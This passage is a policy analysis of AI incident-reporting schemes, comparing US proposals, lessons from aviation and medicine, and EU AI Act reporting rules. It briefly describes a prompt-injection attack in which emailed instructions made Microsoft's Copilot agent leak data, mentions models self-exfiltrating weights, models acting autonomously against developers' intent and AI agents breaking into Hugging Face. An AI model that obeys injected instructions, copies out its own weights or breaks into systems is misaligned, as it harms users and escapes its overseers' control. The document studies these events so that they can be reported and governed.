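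Companies would also have an incentive to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims would mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that a government agency could review the cases before release and insist on broad claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". Broad claims would make more events reportable but bring back some of the uncertainty he wanted to remove. Whether an event weakens such a claim depends on how much risk is unacceptable, which is no easier to settle during an emergency than whether harm is plausible. He doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

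The second phase is the emergency itself. The company would have to notify the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. It could call a phone line open day and night or send a short form describing what happened, the effects and what it had done so far. Ortega chose 24 hours as a compromise, because the company needs some time to understand the event and the agency needs to act quickly. US nuclear plants have between 1 and 24 hours to report, depending on severity. In the substation example, the agency might bring together electricity companies and other parts of government to contain the attack or restore power.

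The third phase begins once the danger has passed. The agency could investigate the cause by reading the company's documents, testing the AI system and, to some extent, examining its inner workings. It could then order all relevant AI companies, including those that had no incident, to change their safety and security procedures. If the attacker had used a method that nobody had anticipated, every company with a similar system might have to add that method to its national security case. Ortega cites the precedent of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, after which the regulator stationed at least two staff at every nuclear plant.

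His proposal covers only AI systems that companies have released to the public, although he says companies could in principle write national security cases for internal use too. He does not decide whether or how it should apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also does not say how hard companies should look for misuse, for example by monitoring conversations. This last omission could matter a lot because the 24 hours begin only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that never looked might never have to report.

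### Reporting before harm, and incidents with AI agents

Developers can often see a danger before outsiders can. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should report before harm occurs. Such a report has to describe a capability or a worrying test result, because there is no injury or damage yet. Most of CSET's form would be blank, and the form has no obvious place to record that a model has gained a new capability.

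AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as email and web browsers, add a further difficulty. Security testers found that they could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent reveal sensitive information without its user's knowledge by emailing malicious instructions that entered the material the agent was working from. Because testers discovered the flaw, it was closer to a hazard than an incident, and CSET would make reporting it voluntary. CSET would require a report if a criminal had used the same method to steal a company's files.

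To understand such a case, an investigator would want the email, the agent's instructions, the tools it could use and a log of each step it took. A model card would not supply these because it describes only the model in general. Dixon and Frase's idea of a flight recorder for AI fits better, but a full log of an agent that reads someone's email would also contain that person's email.

### Where the proposals differ

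The three US proposals would treat the same event very differently.

| Event | CSET | NIST hub | Ortega's regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacy chatbot's advice puts two people in hospital | Must report | May report | No report |
| A released AI system coaches an attacker, whom police stop before he reaches the substation's controls | Must report, as a near miss | May report | Must report within 24 hours |
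| Before release, a company's tests show that its model could help a novice build a biological weapon | May report, as a hazard | May report | No report, because the duty starts at public release |

CLTR's first recommendation would cover the chatbot only if a public body ran it.

Whether a scheme should cover all AI or only the most advanced models depends on which harms its designers want to prevent. CSET wants to know about biased hiring software and faulty medical advice, which are common and often involve ordinary systems. Ortega wants to avoid burdening companies whose systems could not cause a national emergency. His approach would produce fewer reports, so an agency could give each one more attention, but the agency would not learn about cases like that of the two patients in Ohio.

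The weapon example raises a different disagreement, about whether a dangerous capability alone should trigger a mandatory report. Croxton and colleagues built their hub partly for discoveries like this, but the company would not have to report it. CSET argues for making such reports voluntary because there would be too many of them. This is a good argument against requiring reports of every flaw in every chatbot, but a much weaker one against requiring a handful of companies to report a few capabilities that could kill large numbers of people. A law could require only those reports.

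The proposals also serve different purposes. CSET's nine-part form is mainly for learning, and parts of it, such as the ethical assessment, only make sense once the event is over. Ortega's short notice is for responders. A company could send the notice on the first day and the full form some weeks later. The agency would need staff on call at all hours to act on the notices, for example by calling the right electricity company, and separate analysts to read several hundred forms and find patterns, such as four pharmacies making the same mistake.

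## Choices in designing a scheme, and evidence from other industries

The think tanks had no established AI scheme to learn from. Wei and Heim used the experience of other industries to set out the choices in designing one. They compared 30 earlier articles and policy papers on AI incidents, and only three covered every choice. Eighteen did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory, and 21 did not discuss who would know the reporter's name.

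### The seven dimensions

Wei and Heim describe a scheme along seven dimensions, each with a short list of options. The table applies these dimensions to NASA's aviation scheme and to the rules under which medical device makers report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Dimension | Options | NASA's aviation scheme | FDA rules for device makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Accountability |
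| Actors | Who reports, and to whom | Aviation workers, to NASA | Manufacturers, to the FDA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Includes hazards and near misses | Includes malfunctions as well as harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes names | The FDA knows the company |
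| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Public disclosure | Public disclosure, audit and regulatory action |

"Level of risk materialisation" means how close an event has come to causing harm. Wei and Heim add a stage, the "situation", between a hazard and a near miss. The pharmacy chatbot's tendency to misread weekly doses is a hazard, which becomes a situation once customers can use the chatbot and get the wrong advice. Testers can find a hazard before anyone uses the system, but near misses and harm events are discovered through use.

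Safety incidents harm people, property or the environment, and rights incidents violate someone's legal, civil or human rights. In a security incident, an outsider exploits a weakness in the system. The types can need different handling, because a warning about a safety hazard helps other companies avoid it, but details of a security flaw may help attackers. Most of the schemes that Wei and Heim examined do not take reports of rights violations, perhaps because people rather than machines used to commit them. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers both safety and rights, so European authorities have fewer precedents for handling rights incidents.

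### The nine industries

To choose their cases, Wei and Heim took 11 articles on safety-critical industries and drew up a list of 22 candidates. They kept an industry if it met four conditions:

- information about its reporting schemes was public
- academics or the schemes' operators had documented them well
- at least two kinds of people or organisations submitted reports
- the schemes did not exist mainly for emergencies

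Nine industries passed: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Cars, shipping and financial services were among the 13 that did not. Wei and Heim then classified individual schemes from seven of the nine industries by the seven dimensions and looked for common practices. For workplace safety and healthcare, they relied on published research because individual employers and hospitals do so much of the reporting.

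This method favours schemes that already work well enough for someone to document them. It is better at showing how mature schemes differ than at showing whether a new one will succeed. The schemes are also mostly American, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits. The figures below come from single-industry studies they gathered, so applying them to AI requires some care.

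### Mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels

The FDA's experience shows how heavily an agency can depend on compulsory reports. Rajan, Kramer and Kesselheim (2015), cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database, come from device manufacturers, which are legally required to submit them. Patients and doctors can also report, but a database that relied on them alone would presumably be much smaller.

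That 90% is a share of the reports received, so it doesn't measure how many events go unreported. Dolbeer (2015) estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff were the only source of 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also filed, so a single channel would have given the FAA a less complete record.

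Compulsory reporting can also change how companies behave. Kesari (2023) studied American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key needed to read the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

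Vague rules cause similar trouble. When American car safety rules were unclear about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, companies denied that defects existed or gave investigators confusing answers. One company insisted that a problem was unrelated to safety and later recalled cars because of it.

A reporting scheme can accept reports of anything, list the kinds of event it wants, or set conditions based on outcomes, system behaviour or broken procedures. Wei and Heim do not say which of these would suit AI. An outcome such as a death is relatively easy to recognise, but a rule based on outcomes applies only after the harm is done. A rule based on a model's behaviour could apply sooner, though companies would find it easier to dispute whether the behaviour qualified.

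Mandatory schemes mostly cover severe events, which are rare, so Wei and Heim want voluntary channels alongside them. Their evidence on voluntary schemes is mixed. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation scheme and even had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

A channel for the public also has to be one that people will use. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. People harmed by a chatbot may likewise complain to the company that runs it. But some AI developers have no channel for reports of harm, and Wei and Heim found that existing forms do not always record what the harm was. A government portal would probably need companies to pass on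 their users' reports.

### Near misses

Most safety events do little damage. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A scheme that required reports only of major harm would have missed over 99% of these incidents.

Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events, yet in the hospital study harmless incidents outnumbered harmful ones by less than five to one. Hospital staff may report only a small share of near misses, or the two studies may count different things. In either case, multiplying a count of AI harms by 300 is not a sound way to estimate near misses.

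The total for AI would depend heavily on how a near miss is defined. A company that counted every dangerous answer blocked by its chatbot's filters would have an enormous number to report. Wei and Heim add that a near miss generally ends without harm because of circumstances beyond the system's control. Their example is a political deepfake that an AI system made for a user and that social media platforms removed before it spread. On my reading, a filter inside the chatbot is part of the system, so a blocked answer would not count. The pharmacy case would have counted if the pharmacist had phoned the customers in time, because nothing in the chatbot's design ensured that she would notice the mistake.

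Near-miss schemes are usually voluntary, and safety researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt. Aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and construction all have such schemes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. It also asks where a near miss ends and an incident begins, a question CSET would have to settle before it could make near-miss reports compulsory.

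### A regulator or a non-regulator

Wei and Heim call NASA's aviation scheme the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that does not regulate the industry. Such a body cannot punish anyone. It may also be more willing than a regulator to receive many reports, because a rising number of reported failures can make a regulator look bad at its job.

CSET modelled its proposed investigation agency on the National Transportation Safety Board, which also has no regulatory powers. The board lets outside experts and the parties to an accident take part in its investigations, and they have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information.

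The railway scheme shows that NASA's involvement is not enough by itself. The FAA involved the aviation industry early in designing its scheme and limited its own use of the reports in enforcement. It also runs at least eight voluntary programmes of its own, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. A regulator can therefore receive voluntary reports, and I suspect that the promises made to reporters matter more than which agency collects the reports.

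Compulsory reports from companies usually go to regulators, which can check and act on them. Reports from the public can also be more useful when sent to regulators. Wei and Heim cite evidence that such reports improve product safety, especially when the regulator can take enforcement action.

Companies need to know where to send their reports. In the US, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate each other. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center makes reporting simpler by taking many kinds of reports and passing each to the right agency. Reports of railway accidents go to the railway regulator, for example, and reports of environmental damage go to the Environmental Protection Agency.

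### Confidentiality and publication

In an open scheme, everyone who can see a report knows who filed it. In a confidential scheme only some trusted people know, and in an anonymous one only the reporter does. Whether to tell the public what happened is a separate choice. NASA, for example, removes the names from pilots' reports and publishes the lessons.

Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons individuals do not report, and it can persist even in anonymous schemes. A lack of confidentiality may also skew which kinds of event people report. But investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter questions, and anonymous reports may be less reliable. Most mandatory schemes for companies are open or confidential.

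When a company has a legal duty to report, the debate is mostly about what the agency publishes. Secrecy can hide a danger that people could have avoided. Manufacturers, for example, have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. But publishing a report in full can also do harm if it explains how to attack a system that is still in use.

A scheme can share different information with different audiences. American pesticide reports go from local to state to national level, and in schemes with several levels, the lower levels can pass on only what would help others. Similarly, an AI agency could share the working details of an attack only with the affected companies and publish a general account of the failure.

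### Objections and replies

Critics worry that agencies will receive more reports than they can read. The AI Incident Database had this problem even though no one was legally required to report to it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) describes a backlog, two years after the database's launch, of submissions that did not meet the criteria for an incident. It proposes a separate category, "issues", so that editors could keep these reports without treating them as incidents. AI could make the problem worse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that would let AI agents file reports themselves, and acknowledges that such a system would need ways to filter out spurious reports.

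*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the best reply to this objection. Reporting duties can be targeted, adjusted over time and graduated, so that a minor event needs less supporting documentation than a severe one. However, Sidhu and colleagues note that some harms look insignificant one at a time but are severe in total, and a narrow duty with a high threshold would miss these. A second, voluntary channel could catch some of them.

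*The California Report* also says that companies bear a reporting cost only when an adverse event occurs. That is true of filling in the form, but a company has to monitor its systems to detect an event. Automated monitors can produce so many alerts that staff struggle to check them all.

Another objection is that companies will look less hard for problems they would have to report. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. A company could also save money by employing fewer people to look for problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Automated monitoring alone could have missed many of these or found them later.

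A penalty for failing to report may help, but it is hard to prove that a company failed to report something it never looked for. A law could require monitoring as well as reporting, and it could let users, employees and outside researchers report incidents too. A company then takes a risk by staying quiet, because someone else may tell the agency first. Such reports work best for systems with many users, and much less well for models used only inside a company, where few people can see what a model has done.

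The last objection is legal liability, which McGregor blamed for companies keeping incidents to themselves. People and companies in other industries often give it as a reason for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents from each other. They were predicting their own behaviour, so the real effect might be smaller.

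Protecting reports from use in court would disadvantage victims who need to prove what a company knew. A law could protect the reports while leaving the company's logs and emails available to courts. Similarly, under the aviation scheme, the FAA can still act on a violation it discovers some other way. Lawmakers would also have to clarify how competition law applies to rivals that share safety information. Wei and Heim suggest settling such questions before the scheme starts and explaining the answers to the people who will report.

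### Where the comparison with aviation and medicine fails

The FAA's definition of an aviation incident names examples such as pilot deviations and near mid-air collisions, so analysts can count the same kind of event across airlines. AI has no categories as settled as these. Nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes to every entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm was unavoidable.

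Categories can also go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a system for classifying incidents by technology, if it predated the transformer (the design behind today's large language models), would now put most incidents under "other". An AI agency will therefore need written accounts as well as categories, and people to read them. Acting on reports may also be harder than in aviation. The airport in Los Angeles could repaint its yellow "X", but a developer cannot always remove a behaviour that a model shows only some of the time.

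The number of companies is another difference. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and still publish a useful account, because thousands of other pilots could have written it. The most advanced AI models come from a small group of developers, so an account detailed enough to teach the others something would often reveal which of them had the incident. Removing the company's name would therefore protect it much less than it protects a pilot. These developers are also direct competitors that already guard information about their models and training data. With so few companies, an agency can know each one and whom to call there, but close relations between a regulator and a few powerful companies risk regulatory capture, where the regulator starts to serve the industry's interests.

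Few companies develop these models, but many use them. For harm that happens in ordinary use, pesticides may be a better comparison than aviation. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments all help report pesticide harm, because no single group sees all of it. No single group is likely to see all the harm from a model used in hospitals, banks and schools either.

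AI incidents can also happen before a product reaches anyone. The FAA's definition of an aircraft accident covers events only after someone has boarded intending to fly. An AI model, however, could cause harm during training or testing, for example by acting autonomously in ways its developer did not intend. Wei and Heim chose a definition of "incident" that includes such events.

Medicine has a closer precedent. The FDA's definitions of serious adverse events cover drug trials, in which the investigator or the sponsoring company judges how serious an event was. But in a drug trial, patients may feel ill and doctors examine them. When a model misbehaves in an internal test, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs. Users cannot report it, and journalists are unlikely to hear of it. If management keeps quiet, an agency would have to rely on employees. The FAA's employee programmes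 are a possible model, but labour unions help run some of them, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

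## Reporting a serious incident under the EU AI Act

The EU based its duty to report serious AI incidents on product law. A manufacturer whose heart valve injures a patient in Europe has to tell the authorities, and in April 2021 the European Commission proposed a similar duty for makers of high-risk AI systems. The proposal came more than a year before ChatGPT and put no duties on general-purpose models. Negotiators added those in 2023 but kept a definition of "serious incident" written with products in mind.

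### From medical devices to language models

Article 62 of the 2021 proposal would have required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Providers would have had to report once they had established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sets the same 15-day limit in nearly the same words. It also sets limits of two days for serious threats to public health and ten days for deaths, and both numbers later appeared in the AI Act.

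The proposal also copied device law by covering events that led to harm and those that "might have led or might lead" to it, so near misses were reportable. The final Act covers only events that actually lead to harm.

During 2023 the negotiations turned to the large models behind chatbots. The European Parliament wanted their developers to assess and reduce risks, while France, Germany and Italy argued in November for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The deal of December 2023 put binding duties on developers of the most capable models, including a duty to report serious incidents to the Commission. In its announcement, Parliament credited its own negotiators with securing these duties. Because the talks were private, it is hard to say who first suggested the reporting duty.

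The duty to report serious incidents is in Article 55(1)(c), which has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reports must cover the incident and possible corrective measures.

### The four harms

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, classes an AI system's malfunction or other incident as serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four harms:

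- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- an infringement of the duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a legal analysis, points out that the word "any" means one of the four outcomes is enough and none ranks above the others.

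A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident in itself, and most disruptions can be reversed. If an AI agent cut the power to a city for six hours and engineers then restored it, a lawyer could argue that nothing irreversible had happened. The event would still be reportable if the outage killed someone or a surge wrecked expensive equipment, but the reason would be the harm to people or property.

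The Act attaches no such qualifier to infringements of fundamental rights, which need not be serious or affect many people. If a chatbot reveals one private person's home address in breach of EU data protection law, that is a serious incident on a literal reading, although the six-hour blackout may not be. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could find a great many such incidents if it looked.

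The phrase "directly or indirectly" widens the definition further. The pharmacy chatbot in CSET's form gave bad advice that two customers followed, which is a short indirect route to harm. A longer route would be a criminal using a model to write ransomware that later shut down a hospital's computers, so that a patient died during a transfer. In that case a person made the decisive choice, and the model helped. The text does not specify how long the chain can be. A model that explained school chemistry to a man who built a bomb two years later contributed something to the explosion, but it would be odd to require a report from every source he had learned from.

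### A duty on models, a definition about systems

The definition covers incidents involving an AI *system*, but Article 55 binds the provider of a *model*. A model is the trained network, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a chat window, instructions and access to tools. The Act treats ChatGPT as a system and the GPT model inside it as a model.

Read strictly, the Act would never treat a model on its own as having a serious incident, so Article 55(1)(c) would have no effect, which legislators cannot have intended. The sensible reading is that the incident happens to a system, and the model's provider must report it if the model played a part. The EU's Code of Practice takes this approach, with deadlines that depend on whether "the involvement of their model" led directly or indirectly to the harm. The incident rules are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*,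 one of the Code's three chapters. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a copy.

This reading works well when the same company makes both the model and the system. OpenAI, for example, can see what happens in ChatGPT. It works less well when another company has built the system, because the model's provider may not know what the system is for or whom it has hurt. The company that built the system is often closer to the harm but usually has no duty under Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies or fine-tunes someone else's model does not automatically take on all the obligations of a provider.

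The Act may cover a model that is used only inside the company that developed it. The exclusion for research and development ends once a model is on the market, and a company can place one there by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, there is an exception for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others, nobody's rights are affected, and the model does not carry systemic risk. The last condition excludes every model covered by Article 55 from this exception. A developer that uses its strongest model on its own code in Europe may therefore have placed it on the market without selling it. It is less clear whether a model still in testing is covered, since nobody has put it into service.

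Signatories of the Code go somewhat further by promising to keep track of serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The chapter's first recital includes development before release in that lifecycle. But a recital explains a text's purpose and does not create duties, so relying heavily on this one would be risky.

The geographic scope of the reporting duties is also unsettled. Article 55 does not limit reporting to harm inside the EU, so it could cover the two American patients if the Ohio pharmacy's chatbot ran on a model that is also sold in Europe. Article 73 requires reports to go to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, which assumes that the incident happened in the EU.

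### How Article 73 differs

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency calls. It uses the same definition of a serious incident as the rules for models, but here the law itself sets out the reporting procedure. For models, the law requires only that incidents be reported "without undue delay", and the number of days comes from the Code. The official text is the European Commission's *Article 73*.

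| Event | Model providers, under the Code | Providers of high-risk systems, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
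| When the days begin | When the provider learns of its model's involvement | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident |

A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that affects people in several member states. The Code has no equivalent category. Because the definition includes breaches that are only likely to cause harm, a provider could have to report one before anybody is hurt.

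The last row of the table can matter more than the numbers above it, because it determines when the deadline starts to run. A death might be in the newspapers for a month before anyone connects it with a particular model, and a signatory's ten days would start only then. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but it also means a slow investigation postpones the deadline. However, a signatory that suspects the link "with reasonable likelihood" cannot wait for proof.

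After reporting, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. Article 55 has no equivalent rule, so a model's provider can replace the faulty version immediately. That may well be right for users, but investigators will then depend on the developer having kept a copy of the faulty version.

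A national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report and must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. Article 55 sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond to any report, even one about a seriously disrupted water system, which the Code requires companies to submit within two days.

Article 73 also requires less reporting where other EU laws already cover it. For medical devices, providers report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act, because deaths and injuries already go to the device authorities. The same limit applies to providers of certain other high-risk systems if another EU law imposes equivalent reporting. The Commission's draft guidance also addresses this overlap, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

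### Commitment 9: finding an incident

The ninth commitment in the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for meeting the "without undue delay" requirement. Signatories have to keep ongoing records, starting before any incident, because they recognise in recital 10 that the relevant information is often scattered and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident.

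Signatories must also look for incidents outside their own companies. Measure 9.1 directs them to the Code's methods for monitoring a model after release, as well as to police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories have therefore committed to checking sources such as the AI Incident Database. They must also help users, downstream companies and others to report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the developer or the authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises these as additional measures to track incidents.

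This partly answers the objection that a reporting duty rewards companies for not looking for incidents. A signatory that neither read the news nor gave its users a way to complain would be breaking its commitment, even if it had missed no incidents. How hard it has to look is less clear, because the Code requires resources appropriate to the severity of the incident and the degree of the model's involvement, and neither is known until the incident is found.

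### What the report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that signatories must track, document and report, to the best of their knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the material available that shows how the model was involved
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response
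7. what the company recommends the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
9. patterns from monitoring that may be connected, such as data on near misses

The first seven belong in the initial report. The other two can come later, since two days is too short to find the root cause of a model's behaviour. If a company lacks some of the information, it says so in the report.

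The seventh item is unusual because a company in trouble with a regulator seldom has to advise it on what to do next. But the developer may be the only party that knows which other customers run the same version of the model, so in an emergency this may be the most valuable item on the form. Compared with CSET's nine-part form, this one has no section for an ethical assessment and covers the model's behavior in much more detail. The company must also redact anything protected by other EU law, which will matter whenever the inputs include someone's private conversation.

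Near misses appear only in the ninth item, so a developer reports them only as background, once somebody has been harmed. If a model nearly disabled a hospital's ventilators every week for a year, and a nurse prevented it each time, Measure 9.3 would set no deadline for reporting these near misses.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template with fields for this information (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). It is separate from the draft template for high-risk systems, so a company that makes both general-purpose models and high-risk systems may need two forms.

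### From the first report to the last

The first deadline depends on the harm, as the table shows. Signatories can depart from it only "in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the company can report them together but must meet the deadline for the earliest one.

The five-day category covers a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, in which a person steals the files that make up a model or the model copies itself elsewhere. But a cybersecurity breach is not among the four harms in Article 3(49). If thieves copy a developer's model on Monday and have done nothing with it by Friday, nobody has died, no infrastructure has stopped, and it is debatable whether copying a file is serious harm to property.

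A signatory could argue that there has been no serious incident, so the five-day reporting period never began. The Code's glossary supports this argument because the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict. But the wording of Measure 9.3 supports the opposite reading, since it lists the breach alongside deaths and disruptions as something to report. It would be strange to name the theft of a model's weights and then require a report only if the thief caused serious harm within the week. The second reading seems to fit the Code's purpose better, and it makes the Code stricter than the Act on one of the most dangerous kinds of event. However, the Code binds only signatories, and neither a court nor the Commission seems to have settled the question.

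While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an updated report at least every four weeks. An incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company itself decides when it has done enough. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. Declaring an incident resolved early therefore ends the updates sooner but also brings forward the deadline for explaining the cause.

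The records must be kept for at least five years from the date of each document or of the incident, whichever is later. Lawyers may want them in a lawsuit over a death.

### A worked example: the late ambulance

The following case is invented. In January 2028 a Belgian software firm launches an assistant that listens to emergency calls, writes a one-line summary and suggests how urgent each call is. It runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, made by a Canadian developer that has signed the Code.

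On 3 March a woman near Ghent calls emergency services for her husband. She says he feels as if a stone is lying on his chest. The assistant summarises this as a minor injury from a falling stone. A tired dispatcher accepts the summary, the ambulance takes 40 minutes, and the man dies of a heart attack.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The man dies | Nobody yet suspects the assistant |
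| 6 March | The dispatch centre replays the call and tells the software firm | The firm's ten days under Article 73 begin |
| 10 March | The firm finds the summary in its logs and alerts the developer | The developer's ten days under the Code begin |
| 16 March | The firm reports | Last day for its report to the Belgian authority |
| 20 March | The developer reports items 1 to 7 | Last day for its first report to the AI Office |
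| 17 April and 15 May | The developer sends updates | At least one every four weeks |
| 22 May | The developer releases a corrected model and adds idioms of this kind to its tests | It treats the incident as resolved |
| 21 July | The developer sends its final report | 60 days after the resolution |

The Act lists ranking emergency calls as a high-risk use, so both the firm and the developer must report the death. They report it to different authorities, four days apart.

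The dispatcher's role does not remove either party's duty to report, because the Act also covers deaths that an AI system leads to indirectly, as the assistant did here. The duty applies even though the man might have died with a prompt ambulance, because a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough.

In its first report, the developer can give the date, the victim, the chain of events, the model version and the firm's log. It can also say that it has warned two other customers with similar products, and recommend that the AI Office alert emergency services elsewhere. It records that it does not yet know why the model took the stone literally. By July it has found that the model was trained on few transcripts of frightened people speaking in dialect and treated every physical object in a call as real. The final report also includes two near misses from February, when dispatchers noticed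 and corrected odd summaries.

Under the Act and the Code, those two calls became reportable information only because a man died. If either had been reportable in February, the developer might have fixed the fault before 3 March.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the Code. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, Meta had said that the EU was heading down the wrong path and refused to sign any of it, and no Chinese company was on the list of signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter covers incident reporting, so xAI accepted the same reporting deadlines as OpenAI.

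The number of signatories overstates how many companies will ever file a report. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers, and the experts who led its drafting assumed 5 to 15. Companies with no systemic-risk model can sign it voluntarily. The chapter also allows simplified terms for smaller companies, including exemptions from some reporting commitments.

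Meta's refusal does not release it from Article 55. The Act's text, as given in the online guide *Article 55*, requires a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Such a provider might, for example, show its own procedure for finding incidents, with its own deadlines, and explain why these amount to reporting without undue delay.

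A company that has not signed the Code has more freedom but less certainty about whether it complies. If it reported a death after 14 days, it would break no promise, but officials would presumably compare that with the ten days its competitors had accepted. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies, but the Commission can still disagree. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states in a recital that codes do not grant a "presumption of conformity". A company gets that presumption by following a harmonised standard, as far as the standard covers the law's requirements.

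### What a report can cost the company

Signatories recognise in recital 10 that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, compares this with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, under which notifying the regulator of a data breach does not automatically lead to a sanction. The guide adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

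The protection only prevents the act of reporting from being treated as an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office can still read the root cause analysis, conclude that the company neglected its safeguards, and open a case about that. European developers get no protection like the one the FAA offers pilots who report incidents. A recital in a voluntary code also doesn't determine what a national court may do with the report if the family in Ghent sues.

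Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports it receives. That should make companies more willing to share technical details. But the rest of the industry may never learn about an incident, because nothing in Article 55 requires the AI Office to publish those reports.

If a provider of general-purpose models intentionally or negligently fails to report a serious incident, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site, gives the maximum as 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, and under the Act the higher figure applies. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For the largest developers, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is very small by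 comparison.

Because fines can be imposed for negligence, a developer that deliberately avoids learning about incidents, for example by closing its complaints channel, should risk a fine, though the Commission would first have to discover what had happened. A developer that searched properly and still missed an incident has a good defence. When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice.

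None of this was enforceable for the first year. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began only on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The Omnibus and the missing guidance

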